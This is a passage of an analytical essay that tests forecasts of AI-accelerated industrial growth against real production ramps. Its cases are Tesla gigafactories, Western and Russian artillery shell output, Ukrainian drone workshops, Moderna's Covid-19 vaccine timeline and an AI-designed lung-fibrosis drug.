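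Tesla's Shanghai factory took less than 12 months to reach its first deliveries. The company took almost twice as long in Texas, where it started building a factory for its Model Y in July 2020 and held its delivery event 21 months later, in April 2022. This difference suggests that Tesla's management isn't the whole explanation for Shanghai's speed. The comparison is rough, because the Texas factory also introduced a new battery design and opened during a worldwide shortage of parts.

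Permits mattered more at Tesla's factory near Berlin. In October 2020, Tesla was about to move equipment in and expected to start production in 2021, but the state government didn't give final approval until March 2022. The first deliveries came that month. Tesla caused part of the delay by adding a battery plant to its application, which led to another public consultation. A superintelligent planner could have prepared a complete application at the start and answered objections within hours, but shortening a legal consultation period would have required government action, as the scenarios with special economic zones assume.

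Working hours probably affect construction speed more than the number of workers does. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a Tesla factory takes about 2,000 people, which is small for a national construction industry. A site that works around the clock operates 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a site with one 40-hour shift. Western builders could also add shifts if they paid for them and found enough supervisors and skilled tradespeople. With instruction from AI, less experienced crews might be able to do some of this work.

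Distance to suppliers affects both construction and the later climb in output. Lin-gang Special Area's *Shanghai Gigafactory key to Tesla's global drive* cites more than 400 Chinese suppliers. When a part doesn't fit, a nearby supplier can send a corrected one the same day. Denain and Rivière describe a similar advantage for Chinese makers of reducers (the gears in robot joints), who are in the same industrial clusters as their suppliers and customers. A superintelligence could order parts earlier and get more of them right the first time, but moving a supply base would take years.

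Better planning could therefore greatly shorten a slow Western project. Two years divided by five is just under five months, only slightly faster than the best Chinese time. A planner that combined Chinese working hours, quick permits and fewer mistakes might come close to that. Applying the same factor to the best Chinese projects would mean completing a working factory in five to eight weeks.

Tesla's later projects in Shanghai don't show much progress towards that.

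| Factory in Shanghai | Construction began | First product | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 | January 2019 | By October 2019 | About 9 months |
| Model Y | January 2020 or earlier | December 2020 | At least 10 months |
| Megapack batteries | May 2024 | February 2025 | 9 months |

Tesla (2021) gives the start of Model Y production, and Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles* gives the nine months for the factory that makes the Megapack, a large battery for electricity grids. The Megapack factory should have been easier to build than a car factory, and by then Tesla had five more years of experience and the district had simplified its approvals. Shanghai Municipal Government's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024) mentions that Tesla had been using the simplified process since December 2023, five months before it got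 its construction permit, so the nine months leave out some of the preparation. Nine months may be close to the limit for good human managers using current methods, or Tesla may have seen no reason to pay for anything faster.

### Refitting a car plant

*AI 2027* relies mainly on converting car plants, which avoids most of the construction. Denain and Rivière estimate that an American plant can be fully refitted in 6 to 10 months. They give the example of Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, switching from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Ford announced that conversion in August 2025 and planned to launch the first electric truck from the plant in 2027. The 8 to 10 months therefore probably covers only the planned closure, not the design work and machine orders before it or the increase in output after it.

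The refit in Kokotajlo's January 2025 estimate also takes six months, with a superintelligence in charge. Denain and Rivière expect human managers to take 6 to 10 months, so this part of his estimate is cautious. However, his robots would be a new product for the plant, while Ford was moving from one kind of vehicle to another. Dividing the 6 to 10 months by five would give a refit of five to nine weeks, which is a much stronger claim than Kokotajlo's.

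### The physical minimum

Building a factory in five to eight weeks would leave little time for steps that have to happen in order. Builders have to prepare the ground before they pour the foundations, and the foundations have to harden before they can carry a frame or a heavy press. A paint shop needs an enclosed building with filtered air. Engineers can't test the whole line until it has power and the machines are in place.

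Curing concrete, a common example of a wait that intelligence can't shorten, sets a minimum of days rather than months. Engineers usually specify concrete's strength after 28 days, half of an eight-week schedule, but builders seldom wait that long before continuing, because ordinary concrete typically reaches well over half of that strength within a week. Fast-hardening mixes need only a day or so for some uses, and concrete parts cast elsewhere can arrive already hard. A good planner would also schedule other work while the concrete cures.

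Limited space is harder to overcome. Twice as many electricians may wire an open hall in half the time, but not a plant room where only three people can stand. Trades also get in each other's way. Pipefitters can't work safely under a crane that is lifting roof panels, and painters have to wait for the welders to finish. An AI system that tracked every worker and delivery could relax part of this limit by scheduling crews much more tightly than a human site manager can.

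The longest wait may be for the machines. Tesla was moving equipment into the Shanghai building within six months of groundbreaking, so it must have ordered some of it early. If a press takes a year to make, a company that wants a factory in seven weeks can't wait until it has decided to build before ordering one. It would need to have such machines in stock, take them from another factory or design a production line that doesn't use them.

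### The cost of haste

Project planners treat the time to build a factory as something that money can reduce, at a rising price, whereas economic models often treat it as fixed. Planners start with the cheapest way to save a week on the critical path. Once that path is no longer than other chains of work, they have to pay to shorten several chains at once.

Suppose a building takes 30 weeks to construct and its machines take 26 weeks to arrive, with both started on the same day. Extra shifts on the site cost $2 million for each week saved, and the toolmaker charges $3 million for each week saved on delivery. Saving the first four weeks costs $8 million, because only the building has to be finished sooner. Each further week costs $5 million, because the machines must also arrive sooner. Saving ten weeks therefore costs $38 million, almost twice the $20 million it would cost if every week were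 as cheap as the first. In practice, the cost of each week saved on construction or delivery would also rise as the builder and the toolmaker used up their cheaper options.

Davidson and Hadshar warn about this in their estimate of how fast robots could reproduce. A simple calculation from wages and the price of a robot suggests the number of robots could double in about five months. But that would require building factories in weeks instead of the usual one to two years, which they call a 50-fold speedup. They expect this to bring "very large cost penalties" and think it would probably require significant technological progress. They expect only small penalties for a doubling time of two years. A 50-fold speedup would mean building a factory in one or two weeks, so five to eight weeks should be less expensive, but they don't estimate how the cost rises between the two-year and five-month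 doubling times.

A faster project isn't always more expensive. Tesla built its Shanghai factory quickly and still spent about 65% less per unit of capacity than in the United States, because the production line was simpler and the company avoided repeating earlier mistakes. When a project contains a lot of waste, better planning can save both time and money. Once that waste is gone, building faster costs more, and a project whose crews already work day and night is closer to that point than an ordinary one.

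A large penalty might also be worth paying. PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) puts the cost of the Shanghai project at $2 billion. If a robot factory of the same price earned $500 million a month, opening it six months earlier would be worth $3 billion, more than its original cost. The extra cost of building quickly is therefore a weak objection for a single factory. It is a stronger objection for hundreds of factories built at once, because they would bid against one another for the same toolmakers and crews. Paying more would then partly determine which factory got its machines first, but it would not make many more machines available.

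### Prefabrication and robot crews

Some buildings have gone up within weeks. In early 2020, Chinese builders used prefabricated rooms and thousands of workers to build a hospital with about 1,000 beds in Wuhan in roughly ten days. In 2015, a company in Changsha finished a 57-storey tower in 19 working days on site, after spending about four and a half months making the modules. Prefabrication moves much of the work off the site, where it can overlap with permits and groundwork. It would save the most time if standard modules were already in stock. Neither building had to support stamping presses or house a production line aligned to fractions of a millimetre.

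The second assembly line in California is a closer example. Musk said at the time that Tesla had built it in three weeks, under a large tent. Tesla attributed the speed to the car's simple design, and reported that the line roughly matched the automated line in quality and production costs. However, the new line did only final assembly, and the existing factory supplied the painted bodies, motors and batteries. The example suggests that a planner could save time by choosing a line with simple equipment and many workers. Capable robots would make that choice easier, since they could do the manual work.

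The evidence for fast robot construction crews is much weaker. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot as physically capable as a person would produce six times as much as an average worker, with a factor of three from working day and night and a factor of two from matching the most productive workers. These assumptions are about labour in general and were not measured on building sites. Shanghai's builders already worked at night, so most of the threefold gain would disappear there. If the remaining factor of two applied to all nine months, construction would still take about 20 weeks.

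Robots could do better than that if they worked faster than the best people, or in places too cramped or dangerous for humans. But a robot industry would start with few such robots, so human crews would have to build or refit the first factories. Robot crews would mainly speed up later ones.

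## Shells and drones for Ukraine

Before a factory can increase production, the companies that supply its machines, parts and materials may have to expand too. The war in Ukraine is a recent test of how long that takes, because it created urgent demand for two very different weapons. Artillery shells need forged steel, explosives and propellant from a few specialised plants. First-person-view (FPV) drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles and usually crashes into the target. They are made mostly of parts from the electronics and hobby industries.

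### Shell output and its targets

American plants were making about 14,500 shells of the standard 155 mm NATO calibre a month when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). Output passed 28,000 a month in 2023, as Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month* reported, and reached 40,000 in 2024. It was still 40,000 in July 2025, according to Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025). Altman's *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (2026) describes an Inspector General's evaluation that put output at 36,000 by March 2026.

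In February 2024 the Army planned to make 75,000 shells a month by April 2025 and 100,000 by October 2025, according to UNITED24 Media. It later moved the 100,000 target to 2026. Under the latest plan, described in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026), the last 9,000 shell bodies a month would come from suppliers that should be ready by December 2028, more than three years after the original date. Defense Daily's *Army Details Recent Deals To ‘Significantly Increase’ 155mm Artillery Shell Production* reported that the Army awarded expansion contracts in November 2022. Counted from then, the ramp would take about 73 months instead of 35.

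European figures are less certain. *EU supplied to Kiev about 1.6 mln munitions since early 2025* (2025), by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes a European commissioner as saying that EU output would rise from 300,000 shells a year to 2 million in 2025, but gives both 2022 and 2023 as the starting year. Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026) reports that Andrius Kubilius, the commissioner for defence, put output at more than 2 million a year.

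EU officials had overstated such figures before. In June 2024 one commissioner claimed that manufacturers would be able to make 1.7 million shells a year. Journalists working with the broadcaster RFE/RL found that capacity was far lower. Their sources put it at roughly 500,000 to 600,000, according to the Kyiv Independent. The table converts the European figures to monthly rates.

| Period | United States | European Union |
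|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 14,500 | About 25,000 |
| 2024 | 40,000 | 42,000 to 50,000 (journalists' estimate of capacity) |
| 2025 | 40,000 | About 167,000 (official plan) |
| Early 2026 | 36,000 | Over 167,000 (official) |

Denain and Rivière estimate that American and European shell output was flat before the war and then grew about 1.7 times a year. Official figures give the same rate, with combined output rising from about 474,000 shells a year at the start of the war to about 2.5 million in 2025, three years of growth. If Europe made only half as many shells in 2025 as officials said, combined output grew 1.5 times a year. If Europe's starting figure of 300,000 was actually its output for 2023, the rate was about 2 times a year. American output alone grew 1.4 times a year.

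Russia expanded production faster. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) estimates that Russian output of large-calibre ammunition rose from 400,000 rounds in 2021 to 1 million in 2022, 3.5 million in 2023 and about 4.5 million in 2024. Output more than doubled each year on average, but grew only about 1.3 times in 2024. Euronews (2025) also cites an estimate of about 4.5 million rounds for 2024, which includes refurbished rounds, so part of the increase came from restoring old stock. Even so, Russia's faster expansion suggests that much of the Western delay came from decisions and contracts, which better planning could have changed.

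### Forgings, explosives and contracts

One plant forges and machines a shell's steel body, and another fills it with explosive. According to Army Times (2026), the Inspector General considers the steel bodies the limiting factor in the United States. Breaking Defense gives each plant's output.

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
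| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |

These plants made about 46,000 shell bodies a month, 10,000 more than the number of finished shells, so a later step may also have limited output. Money was not the main shortage, since the Army spent $4.5 billion on 155 mm production between February 2022 and September 2025 (Vandiver, 2026).

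The Army and its contractor, General Dynamics, wanted to avoid a long wait for new equipment to make the Army's current shell, the M795, at Mesquite. General Dynamics therefore bought equipment for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt it. The M795 is only slightly longer and heavier than the M107, but by March 2026, 22 months after opening, the plant had not made a single acceptable shell body. The company is now replacing the equipment. A superintelligence might have spotted the problem in advance, but the Inspector General redacted the technical details, so it is hard to judge how foreseeable the failure was.

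Management was also slow to react. General Dynamics missed its first milestones within seven months of the contract. The Army sent its first letter about the schedule in June 2023 but did not order the work to stop until August 2025. A planner that drew the right conclusion in 2023 and ordered the correct machines could have saved about two years.

Europe's capacity to forge shells is growing faster than its supply of explosives and propellant, according to Großwald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* (2026). Lead times for those materials have been 12 to 24 months. Few plants in NATO make TNT on a large scale, and one of them, Nitro-Chem in Poland, makes about 10,000 tonnes a year and also supplies the American military. Eunews (2024) reported an EU plan to add 4,300 tonnes of explosives capacity, enough for at least 800,000 shells. At that rate, 2 million shells would need up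 to 10,750 tonnes, more than Nitro-Chem's annual output. Explosives plants also need concentrated nitric acid, so a shortage several steps up the supply chain can hold up an expansion. In Roaten's *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*, an American army official said that starting up production of these materials took a long time even with the money available.

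Many governments also ordered late. Kubilius warned in the Kyiv Independent's *EU to produce 2 million artillery shells in 2025* that manufacturers were unlikely to expand without long-term contracts. France waited until November 2026 to order an increase at its main shell plant from 60,000 to 150,000 a year by 2029, according to Großwald's *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year* (2026). In Ukraine, the head of an arms company complained that the government had spent five months of 2026 buying shells, which left six months to make them. The country's plants could make more than the state could afford, according to Mukhina's *Ukraine’s shell factories outpace state orders, arms company chief says* (2026). An arms maker has an interest in larger and earlier orders, but if its plants stood idle, they did lose production time.

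Weak demand makes some missed targets hard to interpret. The German manufacturer Rheinmetall planned to make 1.5 million shells a year by 2027, and later moved the date to 2030. In November 2026 it lowered the plan to about 1 million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026). New orders in its weapons and ammunition business had fallen 6% over the first nine months of the year. If the company cut the plan because it expected to sell fewer shells, the cut isn't evidence of a physical limit.

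### What procurement consists of

A buyer and a supplier first agree on an order, which then joins a queue. If the queue is too long, the supplier has to expand, which is itself a production ramp. The supplier then makes and delivers the goods, and the buyer tests them before accepting them. This testing is called qualification when it approves a new product or production line. The table gives an example of each step.

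| Step | Example | Time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the order | Ukraine's shell purchases in 2026 | 5 months | Faster decisions, longer contracts |
| Waiting in the queue | Explosives and propellant in Europe | 12 to 24 months | Earlier orders, substitutes |
| Supplier's own ramp | French shell plant | 2 to 3 years | More machines and materials |
| Production and delivery | Ukrainian order from Rheinmetall | Up to 9 months | Extra shifts, stocks of parts |
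| Qualification | Mesquite, after opening | 22 months without success | Fewer failed attempts |

Rheinmetall's *Major order from Ukraine* (2026) announced an order for a low five-figure number of shells in June 2026, and the company expects to complete delivery in early 2027. Even an established supplier can have trouble with the last step, getting ammunition approved. Euronews' *Rheinmetall shares plunge 17% after profit warning over order delays* (2026) reported that the company had warned of approval delays.

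An AI system could greatly speed up the first step, contracting, but this may not matter much. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) traces the American effort to replace Stinger anti-aircraft missiles given to Ukraine. Officials issued a contract within 20 days of receiving the money in May 2022, but they and the manufacturer later expected the missiles no earlier than mid-2026. The United States had not bought a Stinger for 18 years, so most of the skilled workers had retired and some parts of the missile's seeker were no longer on sale. An instant contract would have shortened the expected wait by little more than 1%.

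Loidolt compares Stinger with three other missiles for which officials also moved quickly. Between 2022 and 2024, production of the PAC-3 MSE, an air-defence missile, more than doubled, while production of GMLRS guided rockets rose by 40% and that of Javelin anti-tank missiles by only 14%. Loidolt attributes the differences to what the armed forces had bought before the war. The PAC-3's manufacturer had begun expanding its factory in 2019, and steady orders had given managers time to find weak suppliers and plan for parts that would go out of production. The sample is small, and Loidolt acknowledges that it is not random. But the explanation fits the dates, because the extra PAC-3 capacity was already under construction when the war began.

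This supports the forecasters' belief in good planning, but it limits what a superintelligence could do after it arrives. It could order every long-lead part on its first day, though it could not have placed those orders three years earlier. Robot companies could order the parts in advance, but that would start the ramp sooner without shortening it, as with earlier educational orders for Ford.

Switching suppliers may not help either. Loidolt cites a study of 35 munitions from the 2010s in which 98% of the critical components made by lower-level suppliers came from a single or sole source. Once such a supplier is at full capacity, there is no one else to buy from, however well orders are tracked, so a planner can only help the supplier expand, qualify a new one or change the design.

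A planner that oversees the whole chain can still avoid building the wrong capacity. The Army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. Without the Mesquite plant, its other plants would make only 71,000 shell bodies a month even if they met their goals, so about half of the filling capacity would be idle. Some of the money and engineering effort spent on filling capacity might have been more useful at the forges.

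A fivefold speedup would cut the American shell ramp from 73 months to less than 15. Keeping to the original schedule would have made it about twice as fast. To do better, the Army would have needed much faster delivery of forging equipment and explosives, and a European-style queue for explosives could by itself take most of those 15 months, or even longer than that.

### Drones from workshops

Ukraine's FPV drones avoided most of these waits. A typical one has a frame, four motors with propellers, a battery, a camera, a radio and a small circuit board that controls the flight. A worker with a soldering iron can assemble one at a bench in a few hours. Workshops bought most of the parts from Chinese companies that already made them for hobbyists and consumer drones, so most of the ramp in parts production had happened before the war.

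Denain and Rivière put drone output at over 2 million a year, from an industry that began in artisan workshops rather than ordinary factories. Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it had bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, three times as many. Officials also said monthly production had grown about tenfold in a year, from 20,000 to 200,000. Plans and purchases are not the same as production, but even if these figures contain large errors, drone production grew far faster than shell production.

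Yet Denain and Rivière's table shows world FPV production growing by a factor of only 1.32 a year because of the war, compared with 1.11 before it. These rates probably describe all drones, which would explain the slow growth. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones of every kind in 2025 and that output had been doubling every 33 months, a factor of 1.29 a year. Much of that total is camera drones and toys, which did not have a wartime boom.

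By a rough calculation from that doubling time, world output in 2022 was about 7.5 million. If it had kept growing by 11% a year, it would have reached about 10.3 million in 2025. Actual output was nearly 6 million higher, a difference large enough to include an entire military drone industry that hardly existed in 2022. Ukrainian output could therefore have grown many times over without contradicting the world figure. A forecaster who used 1.32 for a new kind of robot would be using the growth rate of the wrong product.

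Ukraine's small workshops could multiply their drone output because they were taking a small share of the world's motors, cameras and batteries. An industry that needed most of the world's supply of a part would have to wait for the part's makers to expand, as shell makers had to wait for explosives.

Drones were also easier to test. An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars and flies once, so an army can accept some that fail and, within days, tell the workshop what went wrong. A faulty shell can explode in the gun and kill the crew, so armies test each production lot before accepting it.

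### Redesigning around a scarce part

A humanoid robot resembles both weapons in part. Its batteries and cameras are mass-market goods, like a drone's, but its joints need precision gears called reducers, which Denain and Rivière expect to run short first. Production might therefore ramp up like that of drones for the first tens of thousands of robots, and more like that of shells for the later millions. Reducer production should be easier to expand than explosives production, since it needs neither hazardous chemistry nor the clean rooms of a chip factory. But a robot has to work for thousands of hours near people, so buyers are unlikely to accept the failure rate of an FPV drone.

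Forecasters who expect a very fast ramp can reply that a superintelligence would design a robot without the scarce part. Ukrainian and Russian drone makers did something similar when jamming cut the radio link between pilots and their drones. They fitted the drones with spools of optical fibre to carry the signal instead. The change spread quickly, although it made drones heavier and created a new need for fibre, much of it from China.

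China also tightened its export controls on drone parts from 2023, and Ukrainian companies began making more of their own. In March 2025 one of them, Vyriy, delivered 1,000 FPV drones it said were built entirely from Ukrainian components. This is good evidence that determined manufacturers can replace their suppliers. But about three years into the war, 1,000 drones were only 0.5% of the monthly output officials were reporting. Domestic motors and circuit boards can also depend on imported magnets and chips, in which case the shortage has only moved to those inputs.

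These substitutions were fast partly because drone parts are largely interchangeable and a pilot can test a new one in an afternoon. Redesign went much worse for complicated weapons. Engineers had to redesign parts of the Stinger's seeker before production could resume, which contributed to the four-year wait. Mesquite tried to make the same shell by a new method and produced nothing usable. The PAC-3 programme did better by scheduling redesigns before parts became unavailable. A superintelligence could draw up such a schedule for a robot at the start and do the design work far faster than human engineers.

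With robots, unlike shells, better software can make up for simpler hardware. Denain and Rivière mention that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers instead of elaborate hands. A superintelligence might likewise control a robot well enough to tolerate looser gears, or build one with wheels and fewer joints. This is a stronger argument than the drone makers' record alone, because a superintelligence's advantage over human engineers should be greatest in control software.

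However, avoiding one scarce part only raises output until another runs short. Based on Denain and Rivière's component figures, production of a humanoid that needed no precision reducers could reach about 2.5 times the present ceiling before it was limited by torque sensors and encoders, which measure a joint's force and position. A planner could redesign those too, or help their makers expand in the meantime. Each new part would need its own production line, and engineers would have to run the part long enough to learn how soon it wears out.

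## Covid-19 vaccines and the time taken by testing

Some products need months of testing before anyone may sell them, whereas a Ukrainian drone pilot can test a new part in an afternoon. The Covid-19 vaccines are an extreme case. The American biotechnology company Moderna designed its vaccine in two days, then spent eleven months making and testing it before regulators allowed its general use. The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that the body's cells use to make one of the virus's proteins, and the immune system learns to attack that protein.

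### From the genome to 100 million doses

Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled its vaccine design on 13 January, according to Gigafact. *Testimony of Dr. Stephen Hoge* (Hoge, 2021) gives most of the later dates. NIAID's *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020) gives the start date of the large trial, and *Moderna Ships 100 Millionth Dose of COVID-19 Vaccine to the U.S. Government* (Bancel, 2021) announces the last milestone in the table.

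| Period | Length | Work under way |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 January 2020 | 2 days | Design |
| 13 January to 16 March | 63 days | Making and checking the first batch, until the first volunteer's dose |
| 16 March to 27 July | 133 days | Small trials, until the large trial began |
| 27 July to 30 November | 126 days | Large trial, until Moderna applied for authorisation |
| 30 November to 18 December | 18 days | Regulators' review |
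| 18 December to 29 March 2021 | 101 days | Deliveries, until the 100 millionth dose for the US government |

If the design had taken no time, authorisation would have come 340 days after the genome was published instead of 342. A fivefold speedup of the whole process would have brought authorisation by 19 March 2020, three days after the first volunteer received a first dose. Regulators' review is also mostly reading and analysis, so an AI system might have saved another two weeks.

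Even the first 63 days were mainly physical work. Moderna finished the first batch on 7 February and shipped it on 24 February, after laboratory tests. A standard sterility test takes 14 days, because any microbes in the sample need time to grow.

But the two days of design relied on much earlier thinking. Moderna had worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2015 and already knew which protein to target. It had spent years developing the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells, and made over 100 batches of mRNA for human trials in the two years before the pandemic. The baseline leaves out the years in which better thinking might have saved the most time, as it does for Willow Run, where Ford started with a finished bomber design.

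### What ran in parallel and what had to wait

Moderna overlapped the trials where it could. It gave the first dose in its second trial on 29 May, eleven days after announcing early results from the first, and started the third while the second was still running. Before starting the large third trial, however, it needed results from volunteers who had received both doses in the first trial, a safety report from the second, and animal data showing that the vaccine protected against the disease and did not make it worse (Moderna, 2020).

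Factory preparation overlapped much more with testing. In April 2020 the US government committed up to $483 million to developing Moderna's vaccine and expanding its production. Moderna hired the manufacturer Lonza in May and Catalent, which fills vials, in June, months before it knew whether the vaccine worked. Other companies took similar risks without success. Merck, for example, abandoned both of its Covid-19 vaccines in January 2021.

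Moderna had delivered 17.8 million doses by the end of December. It shipped 18 million to the US government in January, 26 million in February and 44 million in March, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Moderna ships 100 millionth vaccine dose to US government* (2021). It planned to ship the second 100 million by the end of May and the third by the end of July. Production took about eleven months from the April funding to reach more than 40 million doses a month.

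Faster testing would therefore have helped less than the table suggests. If regulators had authorised the vaccine in August 2020, the first people would have got it four months sooner. But the factories were still preparing for mass production, so the 100 millionth dose would probably have been brought forward by much less than four months.

A planner can get more from the same plant. When filling vials later became a bottleneck for Moderna, for example, the company proposed putting up to 15 doses in each vial instead of 10. This needed regulators' consent, but it would provide up to 50% more vaccine per vial without a new filling line. A superintelligence might have suggested the change before any vials were filled.

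The large trial had two waits that planners could not remove without changing what counted as evidence. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020), from the US drug regulator, describes both. The first was the wait for enough people to fall ill. Researchers gave half of about 30,000 volunteers the vaccine and the other half a placebo, and the final analysis required 151 cases of Covid-19. The second was the wait before a case could count. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and a case counted only if it began at least 14 days after the second dose.

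By 7 November there were 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group, and two weeks later there were 196. The wait would have been longer if fewer people had been catching the virus. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* lists the very high number of infections among the reasons for the record speed. The researchers had also recruited many people whose jobs exposed them to the virus. A larger trial would have collected cases even faster.

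More volunteers would not have made side effects appear sooner. The FDA wanted a median follow-up of at least two months after the second dose, because side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks. It also wanted some evidence that protection would last. With 28 days between doses, a typical volunteer had to spend about three months in the trial, longer than the 68 days a fivefold speedup would have allowed for the whole project.

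The typical volunteer must have joined in late August, about a month after the trial began, because the second dose came four weeks after the first and median follow-up after it had reached nine weeks by 25 November. Signing everyone up in the first few days could have saved most of that month.

### Deliberate infection

Challenge trials could have shortened the wait for infections. In these trials, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the virus, so they need far fewer people and get results within weeks. In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed such trials for Covid-19 with young, healthy volunteers, alongside a separate safety study. Tens of thousands of people later offered to take part.

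Supporters of human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, argued that society already lets people take comparable risks for others, such as donating a kidney, and that each month saved could prevent a very large number of deaths. Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable cure if a volunteer became seriously ill, and that nobody knew the long-term effects of infection. Protection in healthy 25-year-olds might also be a poor guide to protection in 80-year-olds, who needed the vaccine most. Researchers would have needed months to grow the virus to medical standards and find a suitable dose.

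The first Covid-19 challenge trial began in London in March 2021, after several vaccines were already in use. Researchers exposed 36 unvaccinated volunteers aged 18 to 29. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill. This supports the view that the risk to young volunteers was small, although 36 people are too few to measure a rare danger.

Under the FDA's rules, a challenge trial would have saved little time on its own. The large trial passed 151 cases between 7 and 21 November, and its median follow-up passed two months by 21 November, so the waits for cases and for safety data ended at about the same time. Starting the safety study earlier would have saved more. If researchers had prepared a challenge virus in advance, they could have enrolled everyone for both studies on 18 May, when the first trial's early results came out. After two doses and two months of follow-up, they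 could have applied in mid-August and had authorisation in early September. Going from genome to authorisation would then have taken about 235 days, 1.5 times faster than it actually did.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, goes much further, writing that the mRNA vaccines took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. That would be 4.5 times faster, close to the factor in *AI 2027*. But nine months is roughly the time from the first human dose of Moderna's vaccine to the vaccine's authorisation, and two months after that dose, the company was about to announce antibody results from eight volunteers. Regulators would have had to accept much weaker evidence to authorise the vaccine then, unless they had allowed a large trial and a challenge trial to start almost immediately.

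Amodei doesn't break down the seven months he would remove. Most of the saving seems to depend on how much risk a government accepts, which a superintelligence could change only indirectly. If it could reliably predict side effects from a few volunteers' blood samples, regulators might need less follow-up. They would first need good reason to trust the predictions, probably from comparing them with the results of earlier full-length trials.

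### A tenfold multiplier for biology

Amodei's main estimate covers biology as a whole. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He guesses that it could make major discoveries at least ten times as often, and so achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

His evidence is the history of discovery. A small number of researchers make most of the major advances, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many discoveries also came years later than they could have. His example is CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

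That example exaggerates the avoidable delay. Biologists saw the unusual DNA sequences in the 1980s but did not show experimentally that the sequences worked as an immune system until 2007. The editing tool followed about five years later. A superintelligence might have guessed the function much earlier, but it would still have needed experiments to confirm the guess and work out the mechanism.

The tenfold figure also describes the rate of progress, not the length of one project. Amodei expects many discoveries to proceed in parallel, while a single drug would still take about a year from start to finish. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. Experiments take time and some have to follow others, which he calls an "unavoidable constant delay". A forecaster who used his tenfold factor to shorten a single production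 ramp would be applying it to something he didn't estimate.

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. Most have a counterpart in a factory.

| Limit | Example in the essay | Counterpart in a production ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Machine deliveries and wear tests |
| Need for data | Physicists lack results from larger particle accelerators | Faults that appear only on a running line |
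| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead | Many small variations in parts that interact |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Permits and safety rules |
| Physical laws | Computation needs a minimum amount of energy | Metal needs time to cool |

He argues that these limits are tightest at first and that intelligence increasingly finds ways around them. An AI system might invent a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, build better instruments, or help to reform the trial system. He doesn't expect the limits to disappear completely.

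Moderna's history supports this argument, since its mRNA technology removed the need to grow weakened virus or manufacture viral proteins for each new vaccine. But the company had been developing that technology for ten years. A superintelligence might need far less time to find such a method, though it would still have to test it and build the equipment. The argument therefore applies better to a robot industry's growth over several years than to its first factory conversion, which *AI 2027* forecasts will take months.

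### A drug found with AI

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that progressively scars the lungs, shows how far AI had changed the timetable by 2026. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that going from the search for a target protein to a candidate ready for the final tests before human trials took about 18 months.

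Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time for this stage at 2.5 to 4 years, and *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts it at 3 to 5. By these figures, the early work went 1.7 to 3.3 times faster. The company still had to make molecules and test them in cells and animals, which may be why the gain was not larger. It says it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project.

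Human testing has taken much longer. The company announced the candidate in early 2021. The first patient in its large Phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026, according to Insilico Medicine. The trial will give 320 patients the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Even if recruitment, analysis and review took no time, the project would last about eight years, including one and a half years of AI-assisted discovery. If discovery had instead taken 2.5 to 5 years, the project would have lasted about 9 to 11.5 years, so AI made it at most 1.1 to 1.4 times faster overall.

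Better planning could speed up recruitment and analysis, but patients would still need to take the drug long enough to show a lasting effect. A trial much shorter than a year might miss effects on a disease that worsens slowly.

However, a better drug could make testing faster. Amodei points out that many trials are large and slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. In an earlier 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking the highest daily dose once a day, and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. A smaller trial could have confirmed a difference several times larger, but it would not have shown whether the benefit lasted a year.

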